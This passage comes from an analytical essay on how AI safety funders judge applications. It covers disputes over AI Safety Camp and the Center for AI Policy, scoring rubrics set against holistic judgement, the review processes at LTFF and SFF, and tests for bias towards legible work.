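Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought the chance that funders had refused the camp for a good reason was above 30 per cent. In the comments on Ellen and Linsefors's appeal, he noted that only two of the papers they listed were from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. He thought MATS had become more prestigious and would attract the best applicants. He objected to counting new researchers, because a few people do most of the valuable research, and wanted to look instead at what recent alumni had produced. He also doubted Ellen's ability to recognise good research, because Ellen had promoted theoretical writing that Kwa considered worthless.

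The alumnus who had given €5,000 replied that the list had only eight papers. If the early camps were good, as Kwa had heard from colleagues, then papers had never been much of a guide to the camp's quality. The alumnus added that Ellen had posted similar writing during the camp they attended, and that the camp had been excellent anyway.

Linsefors answered that most of the value came from what participants learned, and that the list left out papers they wrote later. MATS looks for the best people and mentors, while the camp gives a chance to people more selective programmes reject or miss. Some camp participants later got into MATS, which supports her argument that the camp finds talent early but also means that both programmes can count the same careers among their results.

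She was convinced the camp did good, partly because she regularly met alumni who told her so. But an organiser is more likely to keep meeting people who enjoyed the camp and stayed in the field. To her credit, she also mentioned a participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

Oliver Habryka's objection was harder to answer with alumni's stories. He had assessed the camp for LTFF, which gave it $85,000 in 2021, and he still thought well of the fund's early grants. But the camp had since begun to rely on project leaders who were often little known, and he was excited about only a small fraction of them and their plans, so he didn't think the earlier record was a good guide to the new camps. Arb's 101 careers came mostly from before this change, so they can't show whether he was right.

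Linsefors suspected the disagreement was largely about taste. The camp accepted any project that met a minimum standard and seemed unlikely to do harm, so she expected most experts to dislike most of the projects, but to disagree about which ones. A beginner might also learn a lot from a project that produces nothing useful. If that is right, Habryka should have judged the camp's training rather than its research. But newcomers learn what good research looks like partly from the person leading them, so a weak leader could also make the training worse.

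Habryka later said his doubts about Ellen were his main reason for not supporting the camp, and that he had heard several people hesitate to take part because of Ellen. Yet the next camp received 405 applications, 65 per cent more than the one before. Ellen's reputation hadn't driven most people away, though it could still have deterred some of the strongest applicants.

Ellen suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the camp's relations with the funder. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had evaluated the camp said that its leaders' involvement in protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it. Other donors had to guess at the actual reasons. Austin Chen of Manifund made only a small donation to the following year's appeal, partly because he couldn't understand why other donors weren't keener.

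### What happened to the camp

The camp survived, and by the end of April 2024 Linsefors had announced a tenth edition. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) reported in *Funding Case* that it had raised $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from individual advisers who make quick grants with SFF money. SFF made no main grant and said it had been swamped with applications.

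The same appeal listed about $1.4 million in grants to projects that had begun at the camp. Other funders had assessed these projects, so the grants offer some independent evidence of their quality, but two projects received 65 per cent of the money. One of them, with $305,000, appears to be research that Ellen leads himself. The other, on policy proposals for high-risk AI, began at the eighth camp in 2023 and raised $594,000 from four sources, including Open Philanthropy. It is some of the better evidence that the later camps could still produce projects funders wanted.

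The tenth camp ran from January to April 2025, and AI Safety Camp credits it with published papers, grants for further research and several moves into full-time safety work. When it invited proposals for an eleventh camp, planned for the same months of 2026, it promised a call to everyone who proposed a project on time, including people it would later reject. These calls may have improved some of the rejected plans, but the camp cannot count those improvements among its results.

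Linsefors had gone back to research by then, and the camp lacked a third organiser. It had also become somewhat more selective, with Robert Kralisch accepting 19 of the 31 research proposals he assessed. SFF offered to match donations of up to $110,000, and AI Safety Camp took this as a sign of SFF's confidence. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* (January 2026), Ellen set a goal of $90,000 for the next camp. The organisers also promised to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, which would partly address Habryka's objection.

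The camp's survival doesn't prove that the funders who refused were wrong, because some of the money that saved it came from people who had enjoyed the camp. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative. The camp could have somebody with no ties to the organisers check how many in each group were doing safety research two or three years later. If the shares were 8 per cent and 3 per cent, with 130 people in each group, the difference would be suggestive but could still be luck. The same difference across two camps would be fairly convincing. Even this comparison would probably overstate the camp's effect a little, since project leaders choose the applicants they think most promising.

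## Combining the evidence: written scores or overall judgement

Once a grantmaker has read Ruth's papers, sampled Daniel's log and called the referees, she has to combine the evidence into one decision. She can score each kind of evidence and add up the points, or consider everything together and form an overall judgement. AI safety funders mostly do the second, so the applicants they refuse often can't tell what counted against them. In 2025 one refused applicant, the head of a small lobbying group in Washington, argued publicly that funders should switch to written scores.

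### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wanted Congress to pass laws that would make an AI catastrophe less likely. According to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, its first money came from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who became its executive director, recalls that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. He spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting an employee, and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year.

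In 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. It needed $1.6 million a year, and by May it had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe appealed to the public with a list of what CAIP had done in less than two years, including 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 mainstream media appearances. Three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. He wouldn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette. The appeal didn't raise enough, and CAIP stopped work that summer.

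Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation for refusing. It liked CAIP's policy ideas but doubted the group's political skills. It found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still short of the "especially high bar" it set for organisations whose tax status lets them lobby freely. Money for such organisations is scarce because American donors can't deduct gifts to them from their taxes. Longview thought CAIP was doing good work but saw more promising policy groups than its donors could support.

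LTFF had sent a form letter in March 2024, when CAIP was still popular with other donors. The fund's managers worked part-time and had little time to explain their decisions. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* describes more applications than they could handle well on that schedule. One manager later told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could kill everyone. SFF had funded CAIP before, but some of its recommenders, the people who evaluate its applications, now preferred other policy groups. One of them admitted that he or she knew little about Washington and relied mostly on the opinions of people who worked there.

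CAIP had many achievements that an outsider could count, but its informal reputation seems to have mattered more. Some of the funders who turned CAIP down had heard from third parties that it wasn't worth funding. An LTFF manager who doubted that political advocacy was promising had worked at CAIP until February 2024, so he must have known things about it that a list of meetings couldn't show. But a funder who heard his opinion from three different people would still have had only one insider's view.

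Tristan Williams, a former CAIP researcher, offers some support for the refusals in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*. Several people told him that CAIP had hired too quickly, put employees in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Other advocacy groups had found money, so funders weren't simply opposed to advocacy. Williams still thinks the funders' standards were too high, and nobody he spoke to believed that CAIP had done more harm than good. But he admits that nobody really knows how much good it did.

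### The case for published scores

In June 2025 Green-Lowe argued that AI safety funders judge applications informally and should publish weighted criteria instead. He was a rejected applicant, which gave him a reason to find fault. He had also spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where federal law required written scores.

In those competitions, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. When a criterion had no natural measure, the organisers split it into detailed parts, asked independent judges which parts each applicant satisfied, and averaged the answers. The organisers then published the scores.

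Green-Lowe thinks that a funder must decide what it cares about before it can assign points. A grantmaker who wanted to favour a project she personally liked would have to misstate how well it met the criteria, and he expects most people who work for charities to balk at that. Outsiders can also argue with the weights if the funder publishes them. Green-Lowe could see from one foundation's published rubric that it gave five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project was needed, which he thinks was a mistake.

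Applicants could plan better too. Green-Lowe never learned how many meetings, press mentions or amended bills Open Philanthropy would have expected for $2 million. He says that if he had known in 2023, he might have turned down the job or run CAIP differently. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for AI governance grants, but he found hints of only three in its email, and no scores or benchmarks for comparing CAIP with other groups.

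He thought a grantmaker who still disagreed with a total score after explaining why in writing should follow her own judgement. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could pay for all this with about half a per cent of its AI governance budget, or at least $600,000 a year.

Green-Lowe also believes that AI governance needs formal criteria more than most fields do. People who fund malaria nets can see whether fewer children fall ill, so they gradually learn which grants work, but nobody can observe a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. That is a good reason to distrust funders' intuitions, but it also weakens his remedy, because a funder that can't observe results can't find out whether it has weighted its criteria correctly.

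### How the grantmakers replied

One grantmaker warned Green-Lowe about Goodhart's law. If a funder scored lobbyists by the number of meetings they held, the lobbyists could book hundreds of worthless ones with minor staff. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that nobody accuses restaurants of gaming food inspections by washing the dishes. But clean dishes make food safer, whereas a meeting with a congressional aide helps only if it eventually influences a law. Somebody would also have to judge how good each meeting was, which brings back much of the discretion he wanted to limit. He added that hardly anyone would bother to game a five-page rubric for a $1 million grant. That seems optimistic, because a group that will close without the money has a strong reason to try.

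Grantmakers also doubt that they can estimate cost-effectiveness. An LTFF manager once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to make qualitative judgements. Green-Lowe thought even an order-of-magnitude estimate would help.

A cost-effectiveness estimate would help funders choose between grants if they could be fairly confident of it. Suppose a funder thinks that a year of CAIP's work, at $1.6 million, would avert between 10 and 1,000 micro-dooms, or one for every $1,600 to $160,000. If the range for a research group is $5,000 to $500,000, the funder has learned little about which to choose. Averages can mislead as well. In the comments on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a reader pointed out that even if people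 value MATS graduates highly, MATS shouldn't necessarily get more money, because the next person it admits will probably be weaker than its typical graduate.

Green-Lowe argued that if grantmakers can't estimate even an order of magnitude, they should stop choosing between individual projects and give priority to every plausible one in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. But a funder needs the same kind of estimate to know which category is most effective.

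A second LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formal grantmaking criteria, but Green-Lowe found several foundations that did. The manager's more convincing argument was that LTFF deliberately chooses managers with different principles, so that one can back a project the others have overlooked. A single set of weights would work against that. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could publish their own criteria. The manager had already explained his in many forum comments, but said they would be "kind of a pain to stitch together". Piecing them together would be even harder for an applicant who doesn't know which manager will read the application.

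Funders may also have had reasons they didn't want to put in an email. If they doubted CAIP's leaders, publishing a low score for leadership would have embarrassed people they might want to work with later. To avoid this, funders might give everyone similar, favourable scores, which could make published scores less honest than private ones.

### How LTFF and SFF combine opinions

LTFF scores each application as a whole, not by criterion. It assigns the application to one manager, who considers the likely benefits, harms and cost and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9.

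Averaging favours applicants whom nobody dislikes. If three managers each give Ruth a 3, her average is 3.0 and she gets her grant. If two give Daniel a 5 and the third gives him −2, his average is about 2.7, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. If the third manager had been too busy to score him, his average would have been a perfect 5. Green-Lowe also objected that a single number is still a subjective opinion. If all the managers undervalue the same kind of work, averaging their scores won't correct that.

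The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives more weight to a single enthusiast. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists three tracks, with twelve recommenders advising Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money. For its 2026 round, SFF guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had won a Speculation Grant, one of the quick grants that individual advisers make with SFF money. So an applicant may need to impress one adviser before the recommenders consider the application.

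Each recommender first marks which applications they want to investigate and declares any conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether that recommender should stand aside. Each recommender then draws a curve for each application, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, the first $100,000 might keep a group running, while the fifth might only pay for a nicer office. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, and they can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.

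Tallinn also draws curves, but his show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the process then simulates a large number of ways to delegate the money. The result is a set of suggested grants. In an earlier round, the fund also let its funders adjust the final amounts.

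A very simplified example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose SFF has $200,000 to give, and two recommenders, Amira and Ben, value each $100,000 as follows.

| Use of $100,000 | Amira | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 to Daniel | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| First $100,000 to Ruth | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Second $100,000 to Ruth | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

A fund that followed the averages would give everything to Ruth. If Tallinn trusts Amira and Ben equally and lets each direct half the money, Amira funds Daniel and Ben funds Ruth. SFF intends this outcome, and its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes the process as tending to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

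This suits hits-based giving, because experts often disagree about unusual projects. It also makes it more likely that one person's mistake becomes a grant. SFF had six recommenders in its main track in 2025. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming wrongly excited about a weak project, there would be about a 47 per cent chance that at least one did. Discussion should catch some of these mistakes, and each recommender has a limited budget, but a fund that averaged its recommenders' views would catch more.

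Recommenders can draw precise curves without having investigated thoroughly. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he spent well over the required hours as an SFF recommender in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously examine every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. He advises private donors to look for good work that they know about personally and that others can't easily assess, since the best of the obvious opportunities have probably been funded already.

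### A worked rubric

The grantmaker could instead score Ruth and Daniel from 0 to 10 on their track record, their plan, their references and their effect on other people's work. She might weight these at 40, 30, 15 and 15 per cent, or equally.

| Applicant | Record | Plan | References | Effect on others | 40/30/15/15 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7.05 | 6.25 |
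| Daniel | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Ruth wins easily under the first set of weights and Daniel does under the second, although the grantmaker hasn't changed her mind about either of them. If she keeps the plan at 30 per cent and gives references and effect on others equal weight, Ruth and Daniel tie at 6.6 when the record counts for 30 per cent, and Ruth wins when it counts for more. So a published rubric could entrench or correct funders' preference for visible records, depending on its weights.

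Small differences in scoring also matter. With equal weights, Daniel would lose his whole lead if the grantmaker gave him a 6 for his effect on others. A 6 is plausible because reviewers have the least evidence on this criterion.

She also needs to separate how much a criterion matters from how accurately she can measure it. In the earlier example, evidence like Ruth's papers got a weight of 0.8, and praise from Daniel's friends only about 0.31, because praise is noisier. Suppose the average applicant scores 5 on everything, and she multiplies each score's distance from 5 by 0.8 for record and by 0.31 for references and effect on others. Ruth's 9 for record becomes 8.2, and each of Daniel's 9s for the other two becomes 6.2. Ruth then leads by 6.2 to 5.7 overall, even if every criterion counts equally.

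A grantmaker who has made this correction shouldn't also give the noisy criteria low weights, or she will penalise Daniel twice for the same uncertainty. If his log and some well-chosen calls later provide more accurate evidence about him, she should reduce his scores by less.

A criterion's stated weight may not match its effect on the ranking either. If nearly every applicant gets an 8 or a 9 for references because referees are kind, while scores for track record run from 2 to 10, references will hardly affect the ranking even at equal weight. Rescaling the scores so that they vary equally on every criterion would fix this, but it would also magnify the small differences between reference scores, which may be mostly noise.

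### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about twenty studies in which both had predicted the same things, such as whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. The formulas nearly always did at least as well. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues looked at 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, while the experts were clearly better in at most about one in six.

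In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and three colleagues reviewed research on choosing employees and students, a task closer to grantmaking. When a formula combined the information about job candidates, the resulting scores correlated 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined it in their heads. Experts often notice the right things but weigh them differently from one case to the next, while a formula at least applies the same weights to everyone.

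Funders don't need perfect weights. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up rescaled scores with equal weights often predicted better than experts did. But higher scores on each criterion still have to go with better results. If papers had no connection with safety, a formula that rewarded them would make the same mistake every time.

Because researchers knew who had reoffended or done well at work, they could show that formulas worked. AI safety funders have no such record of the outcome they care about most. They could test a rubric against shorter-term results, such as whether grantees finished their projects or stayed in the field. But a rubric chosen that way might be good at finding people who finish projects, and they aren't always the people who do the most good.

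Meehl thought you should overrule a formula if, for example, it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and you learn that he has just broken his leg. But people find such exceptions too often. The departure of two founders from a small organisation like CAIP might be a sign of serious trouble or just ordinary turnover. Green-Lowe's proposal for written exceptions would help, because a funder could check after a few years whether its exceptions did better than its scores.

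One possible compromise is a method that the psychologist Kahneman used in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers score recruits on six separate traits before giving an overall impression. The total of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall impression was about as good as the total. A grantmaker could do the same with Daniel by scoring his record, plan, references and effect on others before deciding whether to fund him.

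### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same written criteria. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 NIH grant applications using the agency's normal procedure. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer than two ratings of different applications. Despite receiving the same instructions, the reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved.

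The study probably exaggerates the problem, because all 25 applications were good enough to win funding in the end. Elena Erosheva and two colleagues later showed that studying only the best applications can push measured agreement down to zero, even when reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. But funders have the most trouble with applications near the funding cutoff, and those tend to be similar in quality too.

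Discussion doesn't solve this as well as one might hope. Pier's team also found that after discussion, reviewers on the same panel agreed more with each other, but different panels agreed less. An applicant's chances then depend more on which panel they get, even though its members feel surer of the decision. When LTFF's managers or SFF's recommenders reach agreement, another group might have agreed on a different decision.

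More reviewers would help if their errors were independent. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.43 with the average of another three, and a funder would need twelve in each group to reach 0.75. Few small grants could justify that much reviewer time.

Whether a funder should average its reviewers' scores or let one enthusiastic reviewer decide depends on why they disagree. If Amira values Daniel's project because she understands his work and Ben doesn't, averaging wastes what she knows. But if she scored it highly because she read the application on a good day, averaging removes some of that luck. A funder could find out by asking reviewers to rescore a few old applications several months later, without seeing their first scores. If each reviewer's two scores for the same application differ nearly as much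 as different reviewers' scores do, the disagreement is mostly noise. No AI safety funder seems to have published such a test.

### Forecasts that a funder can check later

A funder can also learn from its grants without settling on a rubric. In August 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors proposed that donors and AI governance groups agree in writing on a few indicators before a grant is paid. The group would put a probability on each indicator, and they would check the results once a year. He had seen a grantee boast of making 20 policy recommendations and then admit, when pressed, that only a fifth had led to even partial action.

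His example was a climate group he had worked with in 2025. It gave itself a 60 per cent chance of protecting tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, and a 25 per cent chance of defending some of the Energy Department's loans and other funding. Probabilities like these make it harder for fundraisers to present an unlikely success as the plan. They also make it easier to spot groups that choose only targets they are almost certain to meet. The adviser cares more about whether the probabilities were realistic than about how many targets a group hits, and he would happily keep funding hard work even if it had missed every target.

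The method would have suited CAIP, whose public record consisted largely of activities. CAIP could have forecast how many offices would accept its edits and shown funders the evidence in confidence. Open Philanthropy could have told CAIP in advance whether three offices would be enough.

A funder will not learn much from a single grantee's forecasts in a year, though. A group that gives itself a 30 per cent chance on each of ten unrelated targets should hit about three. If its true chance on each is only 15 per cent, it will still hit three or more 18 per cent of the time. A funder with fifty grantees could learn more by pooling their forecasts, at least about whether its grantees as a whole are too optimistic.

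A group could also predict Congress accurately without influencing it, so a bill passing as forecast doesn't show what the grantee contributed. The adviser suggests looking for the group's wording in the text of the bill and phoning congressional staff to ask who influenced them. These checks are as useful as references and, like them, take a grantmaker's time.

Many donors ask for little reporting because they don't want to burden the people they fund. The adviser thinks a plan should take a grantee about half a day, or about $100 of work for someone on a $50,000 salary. But his firm sells such monitoring. He also recommends that donors who give more than $1 million a year hire somebody to do it, because it involves negotiation and a fair amount of data collection. A group with ten funders might have to agree on ten sets of indicators, which would take it a week. The funders could avoid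 most of that work by accepting the same set.

Mowshowitz thinks that people who constantly have to justify themselves get less done, and not only because of the time it takes. His own blog exists because anonymous donors gave him essentially unconditional support, and he recommends that donors give money without conditions to individuals they trust. That would suit Daniel if the donor already knew his work well. A donor who didn't could ask him for two or three forecasts a year and promise not to end the grant because he missed one.

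## Testing whether funding is tilted towards legible work

The fact that grants seem to go mostly to people who publish doesn't prove that funders are biased against illegible work, though people who think funders neglect such work often cite it. In the earlier example, an unprejudiced funder supported 19 per cent of applicants with evidence like Ruth's and 7 per cent of equally good applicants with evidence like Daniel's, because Daniel's kind of evidence was noisier. Researchers may also apply more often than helpers, or their work may be more valuable.

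A funder is biased towards legible work if it rejects illegible work whose expected value is at least as high as that of legible work it would fund. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 61 for Daniel and 59 for Ruth. A grantmaker who funds only Ruth is biased in this sense. The loss is the same whether the grantmaker set a higher bar for people like Daniel or underestimated him because she is more impressed by papers than by advice.

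Coefficient says it applies the same bar to very different grants. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient aims for each dollar it spends to help people over 2,000 times as much as giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A mentoring scheme and a research project should both get money if they clear that bar. But nobody can measure what an AI safety grant achieved in those units, so outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient holds the two to the same standard.

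### Comparing the weakest grants

The economist Gary Becker suggested a way to detect racial bias in mortgage lending. If a bank holds black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, black borrowers who barely qualify should repay more reliably than white borrowers who barely qualify. Economists call this an outcome test. An AI safety funder could compare the grants it barely approved for research with those it barely approved for helping others. If the helpers turned out to do more good, the funder should have supported slightly more helpers and slightly fewer researchers.

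Suppose two funders each make three grants of each kind, and we somehow know how much good every grant did.

| Funder | Kind of work | Value of the three grants | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Research | 59, 61, 63 | 61 | 59 |
| Fair | Helping others | 59, 72, 88 | 73 | 59 |
| Tilted | Research | 59, 79, 96 | 78 | 59 |
| Tilted | Helping others | 67, 70, 73 | 70 | 67 |

Averages mislead because they include outstanding grants that any funder would have made. The fair funder's weakest grants of each kind are equally good, but it seems to demand more of helpers because two excellent ones raise their average well above the researchers'. The tilted funder pays for research worth 59 but for no helper worth less than 67, which suggests that it turns away helpers who would have done more good than its weakest researcher. It seems too generous to helpers only because they do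 worse on average.

An evaluator running this test has to identify the weakest grants by the scores the funder gave them before it knew the results. If she chose the grants with the worst results, she would mostly get ones that were unlucky. Helping probably has more varied results than research, so its worst results would look worse than research's even if the funder treated both fairly.

Suppose the results of individual grants vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 20 points. She would also need about 100 grants of each kind near the bar to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 8 points, like the tilted funder's. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 232 grants in 2025 from the two Coefficient funds that pay for most of its AI work. If a fifth of those were near the bar, it would take more than four years to reach 200.

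Measuring the results is harder still. Suppose she notices 90 per cent of the good that research does but only 60 per cent of the good that helping does. She might then value the tilted funder's weakest helper at 40 and its weakest researcher at 53, and conclude that the funder should support fewer helpers. Checking logs of introductions and calling the people involved would reduce this error, but she could never be sure she had removed it.

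### Researchers and advocates

Nobody seems to have published an outcome test of AI safety grants. Critics have mostly counted people and money instead. In 2025 Green-Lowe counted people working on AI governance in the United States, using organisations' websites and some LinkedIn pages. He sorted staff by job title and divided managers and support staff in proportion to the work around them. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

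The ratio doesn't depend much on the borderline cases. Green-Lowe left out the 10 people at CAIP, whom he expected to lose their jobs soon, and the 22 at Epoch AI. With both groups included, the ratio is 3.4. When he allowed for researchers who spend some time talking to officials, the ratio fell to just under 3. But he made quick judgements about who counted, and he shared his list only on request, so most readers can't check it.

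Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate is the wrong way round because research affects policy only by making advocates more effective. He argues that a surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders but nearly useless to one. If he is right about how research works, his conclusion is hard to reject. Suppose results are proportional to the number of advocates, and researchers only make each advocate more effective. If a researcher costs the same as an advocate, the current ratio is best only if 1 per cent more researchers would make every advocate 3.6 per cent more effective, which seems very unlikely.

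However, research can have an impact without American advocates. Officials and AI companies read some of it themselves, other countries can use it, and a good proposal may still be useful in ten years. Research that fails usually just wastes money, whereas failed advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. So funders could have good reasons to prefer research, but given Green-Lowe's ratio, they should at least state those reasons.

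It's also unclear that this is a preference for legible work. CAIP could count its meetings, events and media appearances, and funders still refused to fund it. Green-Lowe himself complains that nobody can say how a typical governance paper would prevent a catastrophe. Advocacy and governance research both produce things that an outsider can count but have effects that are hard to trace.

To explain why funders pay for so much research, he looked at the careers of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF and SFF. He found one definite expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, for a total of five. He used a similar method to count 19 people with backgrounds in academic-style research, or 3.8 for every political expert.

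This ratio depends heavily on how Green-Lowe weights people's experience. Fully counting everyone with any relevant experience gives 16 people with political backgrounds and 23 with research backgrounds, while counting only the clear cases gives 1 and 15. He relied on public profiles, included jobs that Longview had not yet filled, and left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. The funders also consult outside political experts, although he suspects that many are fairly junior and that grantmakers can easily ignore them.

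He found it suspicious that funders employed almost four researchers for every advocate and gave grants to more than three researchers for every advocate. But funders who hired at random from a field with 3.6 researchers for every advocate would have roughly that ratio on their staff. The count still shows that few grantmakers had the experience to judge a lobbyist's work well. They might have undervalued good lobbyists, or overvalued bad ones who described their work well.

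### Where the money goes

Breakdowns of grants by type of work are no more conclusive. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one person's dataset of the field's events and funding from 2005 to June 2026, lists individual grants worth $763.6 million. Field-building received $326.1 million of that (43 per cent). Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received $1.04 million, although a rough count of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. If funders had simply paid for whatever produced papers, interpretability should have received far more.

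Both figures should be read with great caution. The field-building total includes large government programmes, such as the taskforce that became UK AISI, which have little in common with Daniel's work. If all $159 million that the dataset attributes to UK AISI counted as field-building, removing it would leave field-building with $167 million, or 28 per cent of the remaining money. If only part of it did, field-building's share would be higher. The interpretability figure is surely too low, because Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for technical research in 2025 covered several kinds of interpretability. AI companies also do much of this research with their own staff.

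A different analysis suggests a strong preference for measurable work. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes a finding that 68 per cent of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. A benchmark produces scores that anyone can check. But the share partly reflects Open Philanthropy's request for proposals for such benchmarks in late 2023. It may have made that request because benchmarks are legible, or because governments and companies needed better tests.

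These two sources disagree about the same funder. Sixty-eight per cent of $28 million is about $19 million, while *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists just $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations. The difference probably comes from which grants each analyst included and how they labelled them. Different labels could therefore change whether the funding looks biased.

Other breakdowns sort grants by subject, which is too broad to show whether funders favor legible work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29.4 million of SFF's $34.2 million went to AI, but doesn't separate research from advocacy or mentoring. Manifund's Trace database covers about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding. Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the subject labels and may have made mistakes, and that some totals are guesses.

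The public records also have large gaps. By November 2026, Coefficient's public lists showed $286.9 million in grants for the year from the two funds. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, they left out $160 million for Resolution, $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Anyone who analysed only the public lists would have missed nearly half of the known total. Most of the missing money was for technical research by people with strong records, so the lists made Coefficient look less interested in such people than it was.

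Regrantors are a useful comparison because they choose grants independently. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that the largest projects they supported between April 2025 and June 2026 included a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI ($100,000) and a fellowship for bloggers ($70,000). Neel Nanda, who gave most of the fellowship's money, thought it had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". This suggests that larger funders miss some good projects. But anyone can watch a film or read a blog, so invisibility doesn't explain why larger funders missed these projects. They may have been avoiding unusual work rather than illegible work.

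### Other reasons for refusal

American tax law makes some advocacy more expensive to fund. Donors can't deduct gifts to groups like CAIP, and private foundations face a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying. Suppose a donor saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar she gives to an ordinary charity. A gift of $1 million costs her $650,000, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $1 million. The gift to the lobbying group has to do about 1.5 times as much good to be equally worthwhile. An outcome test should therefore compare what grants achieved with what they cost the donor after tax.

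One critic who searched Coefficient's 2025 grants for the word "policy" found few grants for political work. Readers pointed out several policy grants of more than $1 million that the search had missed, including one to Global Shield for advocacy on catastrophic risks. The critic replied that these all seemed to have gone to ordinary charities, which can do only a little lobbying. So Coefficient was apparently willing to fund some advocacy, and the shortage of funding may have been worst where the tax rules were least favourable.

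Some donors also decline to fund good work for reasons unrelated to how easily they can check it. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including the welfare of invertebrates and wild animals, and work on whether AI systems have experiences. Moskovitz said this was partly because he and Tuna had limited attention and were unwilling to keep defending so many controversial causes in public.

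Lightcone Infrastructure, led by Oliver Habryka, was among the organisations that lost support. It runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had been an important funder, but after the change its staff could no longer recommend that Good Ventures fund Lightcone, however highly they rated its work.

The donors' own preferences explain this decision better than a preference for legible work does, though a critic who classed Lightcone as illegible field-building would count it as evidence of bias. Much of Lightcone's work is easy to see, since anyone can count the posts on LessWrong or the events at Lighthaven. Its effect on AI risk is hard to measure, but so is the effect of most research.

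Other donors partly made up for the loss. Four of Manifund's regrantors gave Lightcone $135,000. Two of them said the usual funders were hard for Lightcone to reach, though one worked for a group that had joint projects with Lightcone and the other declared a conflict of interest. In 2026 Moskovitz also agreed to help fund Lightcone Commons, a new grant process Habryka had announced, and provided $29 million of the $63 million SFF recommended in its main round. He may find it easier to pay for controversial work when somebody else chooses it.

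Those processes also have limits. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because of his public statements, which it called contrary to its values. LTFF had closed that August, which its managers attributed partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. Daniel is an individual, so such friction would have hurt him even if he had published a dozen papers.

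Doubts about quality can look like bias too, as in the disputes over CAIP and AI Safety Camp, and so can a shortage of grantmakers. At the earlier estimate, 20 hours of a grantmaker's time are worth about $22,000. If she needs that long to assess Daniel, a $50,000 grant to him costs the funder about $72,000 in total. To be equally worth funding, he has to do about 44 per cent more good than someone who gets the same grant and takes no time to assess.

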